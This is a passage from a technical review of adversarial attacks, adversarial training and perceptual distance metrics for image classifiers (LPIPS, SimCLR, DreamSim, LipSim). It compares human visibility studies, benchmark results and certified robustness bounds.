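Their two attacks both look for the permitted image on which a wrong class beats the right one by the widest margin. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) follows the usual pattern of steps and projections, but measures its steps in LPIPS distance. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $\phi$ with respect to the pixels, a small step $\delta$ moves the LPIPS vector by about $J\delta$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the margin. The step that increases the margin most while keeping $\|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta$ is

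$$\delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top (J^\top J)^{-1} g}}.$$

In a two-pixel example, both pixels matter equally to the classifier, so $g = (1, 1)$. The LPIPS vector moves by 2 for each unit of change in the first pixel and by 0.5 for each unit in the second, in perpendicular directions. If the step is limited to an LPIPS distance of $\eta = 1$, the best step is about $(0.12, 1.94)$. The second pixel moves 16 times as far as the first, whereas an attack with an L2 bound would move both equally.

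PPGD puts most of the change where LPIPS responds least. If people also respond least there, the change is hard to see, as it should be under a perceptual bound. But PPGD produces visible changes that the bound fails to exclude if people do respond there.

PPGD approximates the step because $J^\top J$ is far too large to invert. It also approximates the projection. One method moves the image down the gradient of the distance until it is inside the bound, and another searches along the straight line back to the original. On a classifier trained to resist LPIPS attacks, PPGD reduced accuracy to 28.7% with the first method and 45.2% with the second. A defender who used only the second could therefore overestimate the classifier's robustness by 16.5 percentage points. Norm bounds avoid this error because projection onto them can be exact.

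The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) lets the image stray outside the bound during the search, at a price. It maximises

$$\text{margin}(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big),$$

so the penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with the excess outside it. The search starts with $\lambda = 0.01$. If it ends outside the bound, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and searches again, for five searches in all. Should the image still be outside after the last one, a projection brings it back.

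LPA is the stronger attack and cut the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. At that bound, viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed LPA's changes in 27% of pairs, although the paper describes the altered images as imperceptible. Some of the attack's successes therefore come from images that a perceptual threat model should exclude.

### Training on an LPIPS bound

Adversarial training attacks each training image and then trains the classifier to label the attacked version correctly. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) does this with an LPIPS bound:

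$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x') \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x', y)\Big],$$

where $J_\theta$ is here the training cost of the classifier with parameters $\theta$. The inner search runs for every image in every round of training, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version of LPA, which raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 within a single search and skips the final projection.

"Perceptual Adversarial Robustness" compares perceptual adversarial training (PAT) with training against attacks bounded by pixel norms, using ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100. The "all five" column in the table gives the share of images a classifier labels correctly under every one of the L-infinity, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks at their medium bounds. PAT uses none of these attacks in training.

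| Training | No attack | All five | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

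Self-bounded PAT has the best score against all five attacks but loses some accuracy on unaltered images. The AlexNet version is easier to compare with L2 training because the two have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images. It scores 25.5% against all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. The improvement comes from bent and recoloured images, while the two methods do about equally well against noise.

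A single bound covers several attack types more tightly when equally visible perturbations lie at similar distances from the original image. The defender has to set the bound at the distance of the furthest attack. Suppose that under a pixel norm, noise lies at a distance of 1 and an equally visible bend in the image lies at 5. A bound of 5 also permits noise five times as strong, and the classifier has to be trained to handle that too. If the two distances are 1 and 1.2, the bound permits noise that is only 20% stronger. Laidlaw and colleagues found the first pattern with pixel norms and something like the second with LPIPS.

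The experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fit this explanation. The average test attack exceeded the training bound by 76% for self-bounded PAT and by 13% for the AlexNet version. The AlexNet version was more robust, with 27.8% accuracy against all the attacks tested, compared with 21.9% for self-bounded PAT. Lowering the AlexNet version's bound from 1 to 0.7 reduced its accuracy to 16.7%.

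### What training success shows about perception

PAT's results are good evidence that an LPIPS bound is useful in training, but weaker evidence that the bound matches what people see. Training on a set of perturbations that covers five kinds of attack will help a classifier withstand them even if the set also contains many visible changes, and the only sign of these changes might be lower accuracy on unaltered images.

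The size of the training perturbations also strongly affects results. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to the training attack on CIFAR-10 to keep every image within the bound of 0.5, self-bounded PAT's score against all attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, compared with 4.0% for L2 training. Most of PAT's advantage over L2 in that comparison therefore came from training images outside the bound. Larger perturbations help other methods as well. Doubling the bound when training on StAdv alone raised accuracy against StAdv from 54% to 76%, higher than either version of PAT.

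It is also possible to get such a score without a perceptual distance. Manifold regularisation, which involves no adversarial training, reached 21.2% on the same test, almost level with self-bounded PAT, although its accuracy on unaltered images was ten points lower.

In 2021 Moayeri and Feizi proposed SimCLR distance for the same role but did not train a classifier with it. One obstacle is that PPGD's formula uses the inverse of $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the embedding's Jacobian, and for SimCLR this inverse doesn't exist. The SimCLR embedding has 2,048 numbers and the image 150,528, so at any image, small steps in at least 148,480 independent directions leave the embedding unchanged, to a first approximation. If the classifier responds to any of those directions, the best step has no finite length, and the attacker can keep going until stopped by the encoder's curvature or the limits of the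 pixel range. LPIPS on AlexNet yields about three times as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so its output size doesn't guarantee such directions. SimCLR training would probably need a second limit on the search, such as a loose pixel norm.

### Attacks outside the training set

Five attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might try. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers on 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. For each attack, they scored a classifier by its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack. If the small network gets 60% right and the classifier gets 30%, the score is 50.

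A classifier trained on a combination of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks had the best average score over the attacks, 67.76, and one trained on L2 alone came second. Two classifiers trained with the fast version of LPA had the best worst-case scores over all attacks, 3.30 and 3.04, but every defence did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

So LPIPS training did better in the worst case and norm training did better on average. The worst-case lead is less impressive than it looks, because the nine types include LPIPS attacks, which the LPIPS-trained classifiers were trained against. The norm-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues tested got at most 0.3% right against LPA, which keeps their worst-case scores near zero however well they do against other attacks.

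Defences based on perceptual distance also had a weakness, in their case to elastic attacks, which warp the picture. Dai and colleagues found that longer LPIPS training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and they traced the decline to elastic attacks. Worst-case scores within each of the other attack types rose. Elastic and StAdv attacks were also the hardest to defend against across all 16 classifiers. Warping therefore remained a problem even for defences that use a perceptual distance, which, unlike a pixel norm, treats a slight bend as a small change.

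## Changes that people see and the encoder misses

A bound on embedding distance is unsafe if it lets through changes that people plainly see. Embedding distances have no natural unit, so calling one "small" requires a comparison. Take a photograph $x$ and two altered versions, $x'$ with an obvious change and $x''$ with a change that hardly anyone notices. The encoder misses the obvious change if

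$$d(x,x') \le d(x,x'') \quad \text{although} \quad p(x,x') \gg p(x,x''),$$

where $p$ is again the share of viewers who notice. Any bound wide enough to include the invisible change then admits the obvious one too, however well distance and visibility correlate over other images.

### Colour

Moayeri and Feizi attributed SimCLR's poor fit on recolouring attacks to the colour distortions in its training, but they did not test that explanation. A test would train two encoders that differ only in whether the training images had their colours distorted, then measure the same recoloured photographs with both. If they are right, the encoder trained without the distortions should give recolouring a larger distance relative to equally visible noise. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for adversarial recolouring. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that stronger augmentation lowers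 agreement with people, which is consistent with this explanation, but they studied supervised classifiers and did not isolate the effect of colour. Any network that learns to recognise objects may also be insensitive to the exact shade of a car, whatever its augmentations.

The DINOv2-based distance JLD shows a hint of the same tolerance. Saini and colleagues took one photograph, mixed blur and colour changes in varying proportions, and traced out the altered images that had equal JLD. They could go 2.33 times as far in the colour direction as in the blur direction, compared with 1.61 times for LPIPS on VGG, a network trained with labels. Some of this tolerance is appropriate, since people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness, and JLD deliberately blurs colours before encoding the image. It is hard to say from one photograph how much tolerance is too much.

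### Recolouring attacks rated by people

*SCOOTER* provides a larger set of recoloured images with human ratings. Its 346 participants rated images one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered images came from six unrestricted attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. To count as imperceptible, an attack's images needed a mean rating within 0.2 of the mean for real photographs.

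All six attacks failed, although earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible. The best of them, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, while the real photographs in the same experiment averaged 0.59. A seventh attack, tested later, also failed, with a gap of about 1.0.

The study also used DINOv2 to measure how far each set of altered images is from the set of real photographs. The Fréchet distance compares the means and spreads of the two sets of embeddings, and the kernel distance compares how similar embeddings are within and between the sets. The success rate in the table is the share of photographs for which the attack fooled the classifier.

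| Attack | Method | Mean rating | Success rate | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 8% | 1,865 | 0.049 |
| SemAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 14% | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 43% | 793 | 0.235 |
| DA | Diffusion | −1.39 | 45% | 696 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 31% | 548 | 0.074 |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 92% | 147 | 0.067 |

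The Fréchet distances rank the attacks in the reverse of the human order. People found NCF's images the most obviously modified, but NCF has the smallest distance, and AdvPP has the largest. *SCOOTER* treats this as a serious warning about automatic metrics.

But the number of images probably explains much of the reversal. Fréchet distances estimated from few images tend to be too large, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. Except for cAdv, attacks with higher success rates have smaller Fréchet distances.

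The kernel distance is usually estimated in a way that avoids this bias, and it ranks AdvPP and SemAdv closest to real photographs, as people do. But it still places the two most visible recolouring attacks far closer to real photographs than ACA and DA. ACA's large distance is defensible, because it produces practically new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, and anyone shown both would see the difference. DA, however, mostly alters edges and textures in the background, and people rated NCF's images as more obviously modified than DA's, even though NCF's kernel distance is about a sixth as large.

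This is consistent with the encoder giving colour too little weight, but doesn't establish that it does. Both distances compare whole collections of images, so they can stay small even if a red car turns blue and a blue one turns red. Measuring the distance from each altered image to its own original would be a better test, and the published images and ratings are enough to run it.

### What cropping and blurring should hide

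SimCLR's other training augmentations suggest more changes that the encoder may miss. Suppose a small detail, such as a bird near the edge of the sky, falls inside a random crop with probability $q$. Exactly one of the two views contains the bird with probability $2q(1-q)$, and both do with probability $q^2$. With $q = 0.5$, these are 50% and 25%.

Recording the bird therefore makes the embeddings of the two views less alike in half of all cases and can help match them in only a quarter. It rarely helps to record details that crops often miss. Cropping also changes the size and position of everything that remains. SimCLR distance is therefore probably too small when someone removes a minor object, shifts the picture or zooms in slightly.

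Blurring removes fine patterns. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $P$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}.$$

A blur with $\sigma = 2$ leaves less than 1% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, but about 73% in stripes that repeat every 16. If only one view is blurred, only the coarser stripes can help match the two views. SimCLR distance should therefore also understate visible softening, sharpening and loss of texture.

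These are predictions from the training recipe, and the projection head weakens them. A network trained to ignore ordinary blur also doesn't learn to ignore every fine pattern, so noise designed by an attacker can still move the embedding a long way.

### Fewer numbers than pixels

An encoder that outputs fewer numbers than it receives must be insensitive to some changes in its input, whatever augmentations it was trained with. SimCLR turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 numbers, so at least 98.6% of pixel directions have no first-order effect on its embedding. Longer steps usually change the embedding, because these directions shift as the image changes, but an attacker can take small steps and recompute the directions after each one.

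For example, a much simpler encoder could divide the picture into 683 square blocks, each a little under 9 pixels wide, and record the average red, green and blue of each block, which also gives about 2,048 numbers. A block that is half black and half white gets the same three numbers as a plain grey block, so the encoder misses this obvious change, just as it misses a speckle within the block that is too faint to see.

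The count of directions the encoder ignores includes both changes that people can see and changes that they can't, so it is limited evidence that the encoder differs from human vision. People ignore most directions too. The eye has only three kinds of colour receptor, so if a spectrum of light is sampled at 31 wavelengths, at least 28 of the 31 directions have no effect on what a person sees. Screens rely on this when they show yellow by mixing red and green light. An encoder could ignore 98.6% of directions and still be an excellent model of human vision, provided it ignored the same ones that people do.

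JLD uses a lens that keeps 64 of the 384 directions in the early features, and dropping the rest improves its agreement with human ratings. Saini and colleagues found that ordinary distortions mostly move the features in the dropped directions. Across 24 types of distortion, the lens keeps a median of 10.6% of the squared change, compared with the 16.7% it would keep if the changes had no preferred direction.

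Moayeri and Feizi count SimCLR's short output as an advantage, and it does help their linear detector, which has only 2,049 parameters to fit. But when the distance is used to bound attacks, an output shorter than the image guarantees that there are directions the distance doesn't restrict. Only tests with people can show whether they would see changes in those directions. Counting dimensions doesn't prove that such directions exist for LPIPS on AlexNet, whose output is longer than the image.

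### Model metamers

Experiments on model metamers come close to such a test. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are lights with different spectra that look identical. A model metamer is an image that a network treats as equivalent to another image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, produced them as follows:

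1. Pass a natural photograph through a network and record the activations at one stage.
2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels step by step until its activations at that stage nearly match the recorded ones.
3. Show the result to people and ask them which of 16 kinds of object it contains.

If $\phi$ is the output of the chosen stage, the second step searches for

$$\min_{x'} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2$$

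from a starting point that has nothing to do with $x$. When the search succeeds, $x'$ is a very small embedding distance from the photograph. A network with the same blind spots as people would give images that people recognise.

Metamers from the late stages of networks, where embeddings come from, were often completely unrecognisable to people. This was true of both supervised and self-supervised networks, including SimCLR. Someone who can't recognise a panda in an image can certainly tell that image apart from a photograph of a panda. The metamers therefore show, as counting dimensions cannot, that these encoders ignore some plainly visible changes.

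These metamers are a bigger problem for a defender than a few visible specks that the encoder misses. Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise. If SimCLR distance limits an attack on a separate classifier, a SimCLR metamer of a panda could therefore fool that classifier while being almost no distance from the original image. Adversarial training with that bound would then teach the classifier to label something close to noise as a panda.

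A loose pixel norm would exclude many of these images, since they start from noise and may end far from the original photograph, but it would help only against the most extreme cases. The experiment doesn't show how visible a change can be when both pixel norm and embedding distance are limited.

Feather and colleagues made metamers more recognisable to people by changing how they trained the networks, but a gap between networks and people remained. The networks' blind spots also seemed partly specific to each network, rather than something every good recogniser must have. A distance that combines several encoders might therefore be harder to exploit, because a visible change would have to go undetected by all of them.

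### Two attacks with the same LPIPS bound

Moayeri and Feizi's argument holds only if distance keeps tracking visibility when an attacker optimises against it. Nobody seems to have published a study in which people viewed images from an attack bounded by SimCLR distance. The closest evidence comes from PPGD and LPA, the two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues bounded by LPIPS on AlexNet.

| LPIPS bound | PPGD, noticed | LPA, noticed | PPGD, success | LPA, success |
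|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% | 47.9% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% | 68.6% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 91.8% | 100% |

Chance is unlikely to explain why viewers noticed LPA more often. Even if each of the roughly 133 image pairs per condition counts as only one observation, the gaps at 0.5 and 1 are 3.9 and 3.5 standard errors. (The gap at 0.25 is only about 1.9.)

One explanation is that LPA, which is much better at fooling the classifier, produces visible changes that LPIPS scores too low. Optimisation would then be making distance an unreliable measure of visibility, as a defender would fear.

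But attacks with the same bound can produce images at different distances. Both attacks project an image back only if it lies outside the bound, so either can finish well inside it. Suppose LPIPS tracks visibility perfectly and PPGD is less visible only because it leaves part of its bound unused. PPGD at a bound of 1 was about as visible as LPA at 0.5, so its images would have to lie at a distance of about 0.5 or less. PPGD at a bound of 0.5 was less visible than LPA at 0.25, so its images would have to lie below 0.25. In both cases, PPGD would be using no more than about half of its bound.

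That seems like a lot of the bound to leave unused. An attack that keeps running into the bound should finish close to it, because the projection moves the image only just inside. PPGD's lower success rates are consistent with stopping short of the bound, but also with using the whole bound less effectively.

The correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and visibility is a weak hint of unused room. If the two attacks had equal mean distances at every bound, a straight line would predict the same visibility for both at each bound. When the noticing rates of two such conditions differ by $g$ percentage points, their squared errors sum to at least $g^2/2$. The three gaps of 7, 18 and 20 points therefore give a minimum of about 387. The correlation implies a total squared error of about 870 over all 21 conditions, so these six would account for at least 44% of it. That is possible, but they would account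 for only 29% if errors were spread evenly.

Laidlaw and colleagues plot the mean distances but don't list their values. Anyone can still measure the distances between the released image pairs and compare PPGD with LPA at equal distances.

If PPGD merely stops short, LPIPS remains a good measure, and the defender can tighten the bound until few enough viewers notice LPA's changes. If LPA is exploiting LPIPS, a tighter bound is less reassuring, because a better attack might find more visible changes at the same distance. Either way, a limit calibrated on PPGD's 9% would be too loose, since the same bound admits LPA images that 27% of viewers noticed.

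### Distances that assess well and optimise badly

Research on image enlargement has found a similar gap between judging images and optimising them. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network called SwinIR to restore photographs shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. They trained it to reduce a network-based distance between its output and the original photograph.

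They built six such distances in the style of DISTS, each from a different underlying network. Then they compared how well each distance agreed with human ratings on four benchmarks and how good the restored photographs looked when that distance was used in training. They scored the photographs with four automatic quality measures that need no reference image, where higher values mean better pictures.

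| Network behind the distance | Distance alone | Distance plus adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random weights | 57.99 | 55.71 |
| VGG-16 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| CLIP-ViT | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| Swin-T | 57.85 | 61.87 |

VGG-16 with random weights agreed least with people on every benchmark, but as the sole training target it gave better scores than ResNet-50 and CLIP-ViT. CLIP-ViT did worse than training on pixel error alone, which scored 51.98. Agreement with human ratings was therefore a poor guide to the results of minimising the distance.

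The restored photographs also tended to have visible checkerboard patterns, including those produced by training with the ordinary VGG-16 distance. Zhang and colleagues designed their distances to be injective, meaning that two different images never get exactly the same features, but this didn't prevent the patterns. This bears on the dimension argument because a distance that ignores no direction completely can still respond far too weakly to an obvious change.

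The scores need some caution because no people judged the restored photographs and the automatic measures disagree. CLIP-ViT's results score far below ResNet-50's on MANIQA (28.0 against 46.7) but above them on LIQE (59.0 against 54.4). Training SwinIR also differs from an attack, because its parameters have to work for many images, whereas an attacker trying to cause a wrong label can adjust each pixel of a single image. That freedom should make weaknesses in a distance easier to exploit.

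The last column adds an adversarial loss, which is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. A second network learns to tell restored photographs from real ones, and SwinIR is trained both to fool it and to reduce the distance. With this addition, the five distances built on trained networks score within half a point of one another. A defender might similarly combine an embedding bound with a test for unnatural images. The test could exclude noise-like metamers and checkerboards, but it would do little against a realistic change, such as a red car convincingly turned blue.

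## Changes that the encoder registers and people do not see

Embedding distance can also be large for a change that nobody notices. Let $x'$ now be the version of a photograph with the invisible change and $x''$ the version with the obvious one. The encoder overreacts if

$$d(x,x') \ge d(x,x'') \quad \text{although} \quad p(x,x') \ll p(x,x'').$$

A bound tight enough to exclude the obvious change then leaves the invisible one undefended, and a wider bound admits both.

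### How far a small change can move an embedding

With $J$ again standing for the embedding's Jacobian, the encoder's local sensitivity is the largest factor by which a small pixel change $\delta$ can grow on its way through the network:

$$s(x) = \max_{\delta \neq 0} \frac{\|J\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and the encoder outputs $5(a-b)$ and $0.5(a+b)$. Raising both pixels by one level moves the embedding by 1, while raising $a$ by one level and lowering $b$ by one moves it by 10. Both changes have an L2 norm of about 1.41, so the encoder multiplies their size by about 0.71 and 7.1 respectively. The larger factor, 7.1, is its local sensitivity.

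Suppose people can't see a one-level difference between the two pixels but easily see both pixels brighten by ten levels. Both changes have an embedding distance of 10, so no bound on this distance can allow the invisible change and exclude the visible one.

An encoder whose output is much shorter than its input necessarily responds much more strongly to some input directions than to an average one. For SimCLR, $J$ stretches at most 2,048 of the 150,528 independent directions, and none by a factor of more than $s$. To a first approximation, then, $J$ stretches random noise by a factor of at most $s\sqrt{2{,}048/150{,}528}$, or about $s/8.6$. An attacker who knows the encoder can move the embedding at least 8.6 times as far as random noise of the same size does, so tests with random noise can miss this weakness.

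The distance may also be small when the noise targets a model other than the one used to measure it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked models that take images and text, with an L-infinity bound of 8 levels. The mean LPIPS distance was 0.067, slightly less than the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the picture. The paper does not claim that the changes are invisible, since some can be seen on close inspection.

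### Reversing the judgements of perceptual metrics

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* tested attacks on the distance itself. It used 12,227 forced-choice triplets from BAPPS for which every viewer had picked the same version as closer to the reference. The attack altered that version until the distance ranked it as the farther one. The table covers triplets for which the distance matched the viewers' choice before the attack. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 3.8 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the third column gives the root-mean-square change in levels.

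| Distance | Reversed by PGD | Size of PGD change | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | 24% | 1.9 | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 1.8 | 18% |
| DISTS | 21% | 2.6 | 67% |
| LPIPS on AlexNet | 78% | 1.3 | 82% |
| LPIPS on VGG | 88% | 1.0 | 66% |
| WaDIQaM-FR (a network-based quality measure) | 100% | 0.7 | 31% |

Pixel L2 is a useful baseline because a perturbation can change a pixel L2 distance by at most the perturbation's own norm. Its 24% reversal rate must therefore come from triplets whose two versions were almost equally far from the reference. LPIPS on AlexNet had more than three times as many reversals, with smaller perturbations. The comparison is rough because LPIPS may also have had more near-ties, but the more likely explanation for most of the gap is that LPIPS amplifies the perturbations.

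The researchers checked the perturbations by eye and did not test viewers. This check is fairly convincing for the PGD changes, which average one or two levels, but less so for the one-pixel attack, because a bright dot on a dark patch of 64 by 64 pixels can be easy to see.

An attacker can mislead a distance without having access to it. The same paper describes an attack that bent images to mislead LPIPS on AlexNet, then tested the 2,726 that still looked unaltered on other distances. These images reversed 31% of the correct judgements of PIM, a metric trained on consecutive video frames without human ratings, compared with 4% for pixel L2. PIM was designed to be robust to small shifts, and it agreed with people on about 90% of these triplets before the attack. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised the share of reversed judgements to 39% for PIM and 12% for pixel L2.

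### DreamSim, DINO and CLIP under attack

*LipSim* ran a similar test on NIGHTS, altering the reference image instead. The scores below are the percentages of triplets on which each distance agreed with people, so random choice would give 50%. The column headings are L2 norms, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Distance | No attack | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
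| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These perturbations are tiny. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a norm of 2 corresponds to 510 on the 0–255 scale, or about 1.3 levels per value. That is below 600, the smallest L2 bound that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, at which viewers noticed very few changes.

DINO held out longest, though "longest" here means that it fell below chance at a norm of 2 instead of 0.5 or 1. DreamSim combines all three encoders, yet it was much easier to mislead than DINO alone. Joining encoders gave the attacker the most sensitive of them to work with. (The single encoders appear to be versions fine-tuned on NIGHTS, since untuned DINO scores only about 90%.)

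A reversed choice doesn't show which of the two distances went wrong, because altering the reference changes both. The direct attack in *LipSim* gives clearer evidence. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, it searched for the perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 1 that moved DreamSim's embedding furthest. The average distance between the original and altered embeddings was 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. The paper also shows unattacked photographs that are as far from the originals as the attacked versions are, but whose subjects are different.

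### Self-supervised encoders and their training objectives

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of search against DINO and DINOv2 in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, with an L-infinity bound of 8 levels. The attack maximised Euclidean embedding distance and used no labels. It cut the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on embeddings of small photographs (CIFAR-10) from 94% to 1% for DINO and from 98% to 4% for the larger DINOv2. It also ruined other uses of the embeddings, such as estimating how far away objects are. Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers often noticed noise at this bound, so some of these perturbations were probably visible.

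*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that a DINOv2-based detector of AI-generated images was more resistant to attacks, and attributes this to DINOv2's training objective. The attacks fooled the detector at most 62% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether contrastive training, the method SimCLR uses, makes an encoder more sensitive. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) argues that it does. SimCLR pushes apart the embeddings of different images, even when both are photographs of cats. The embeddings therefore spread out evenly instead of forming well-separated classes, and a small perturbation can move an image into another class. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between embeddings of different classes was 1.19 times the distance within a class for SimCLR and 1.98 times for a supervised network. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive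 Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adding labels to contrastive training improved robustness, which fits this account.

A larger comparison contradicts it. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all ResNet-50 networks with a linear classifier on top. Their figures are for ImageNet, averaged over many attacks.

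| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL (matches a teacher, as DINO does) | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% |

One contrastive encoder ranks above BYOL and the other below it, so the contrastive objective alone can't explain the ranking. Çağatan and colleagues attribute MoCo v3's advantage to details such as an extra prediction head and a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Architecture also matters. When a vision transformer replaces the ResNet, DINO's loss falls to 42% while MoCo v3's rises to 51% or more.

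The contradiction is only partial. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder lost 53% of its accuracy, SimCLR lost 58%, and the others lost between 64% and 79%. Under the same attack on ImageNet, SimCLR lost 65% and the supervised encoder lost 49%. These results give little reason to expect SimCLR to be unusually stable.

These losses also measure embedding distance only indirectly. A linear classifier can give a wrong label after a small movement of the embedding, or keep the same label after a large one. Çağatan and colleagues found that how much the classifier magnified such movements varied a great deal between encoders.

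Their comparison includes a version of BYOL trained without colour distortions. Under attacks tailored to each image, it loses 60% of its accuracy and ordinary BYOL loses 56%. Dropping the distortions might make an encoder more sensitive to the recolouring of cars, but these figures suggest it would not make the encoder much more sensitive to noise. The same two versions of BYOL could also be used to test Moayeri and Feizi's explanation of why SimCLR underrates recolouring.

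### What SimCat detects

Sensitivity to faint changes is useful to somebody who wants to detect attacks. Moayeri and Feizi built a detector, SimCat, that computes the SimCLR embedding of a single image and applies a linear rule:

$$\text{attacked if } \; w \cdot \phi(x) + b > 0.$$

Only $w$ and $b$ need training. The ImageNet test mixed clean photographs with images altered by eight kinds of attack: the seven from Laidlaw and colleagues' study and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 perturbation that fools the classifier. SimCat's accuracy was 68.5% with five training samples per attack and 79.2% with 100. The same rule applied to a supervised network's embeddings was 4.4 percentage points less accurate.

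The embedding evidently registers changes that many viewers miss. But the seven attacks used the study's large bounds, at which viewers answered "different" 46% of the time on average. Under the simple signal-detection model, viewers with that hit rate and 4.1% false alarms would be right about 79% of the time if they favoured neither answer. SimCat's score is practically the same, but it achieves this without the original, which the viewers had for comparison.

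SimCat was less accurate on fainter changes. Moayeri and Feizi trained it on seven of the attacks, with 20 samples of each, and tested it on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is probably the faintest. It was right 51% of the time. The small and medium bounds of the original study would make a better test, because viewers rarely noticed changes within them.

SimCat also uses the direction in which an embedding moves, which a distance discards. The rule works on single images only if attacks tend to push embeddings the same way, along $w$. Such a push can be short compared with the distance between two ordinary photographs and still stand out, if clean images vary little in that direction. Attacks can therefore be easy to detect even when the embedding distance is small, so good detection is weak evidence about whether distance matches visibility. Detection fell from 73.2% to 39.3% when the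 researchers aimed attacks at the detector.

### An encoder that cannot stretch a change

One remedy is to build an encoder whose sensitivity has a known limit. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le \|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

If each layer in a chain satisfies this inequality, the whole chain does too, because it can scale a distance by no more than the product of the layers' largest possible factors, each of which is at most 1. *LipSim* builds its encoder from 27 such layers. It trains the encoder to imitate DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, rescales the output to length 1, and then fine-tunes the encoder on the human choices in NIGHTS.

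The design allows a certificate for each triplet. Let $x$ be the reference and $x_0$ and $x_1$ the two candidates. Because all embeddings have length 1, the gap between the two cosine distances is

$$d(x,x_1) - d(x,x_0) = f(x)\cdot\big(f(x_0) - f(x_1)\big).$$

A perturbation $\delta$ of the reference moves $f(x)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so it changes the gap by at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2$. The choice between the candidates can't reverse while

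$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{|d(x,x_1) - d(x,x_0)|}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}.$$

For instance, suppose the reference's embedding is (1, 0) and the candidates' are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The candidates are at distances 0.2 and 0.4 from the reference, their embeddings are 0.283 apart, and $R$ is about 0.71. No perturbation with an L2 norm below $R$ can change the answer.

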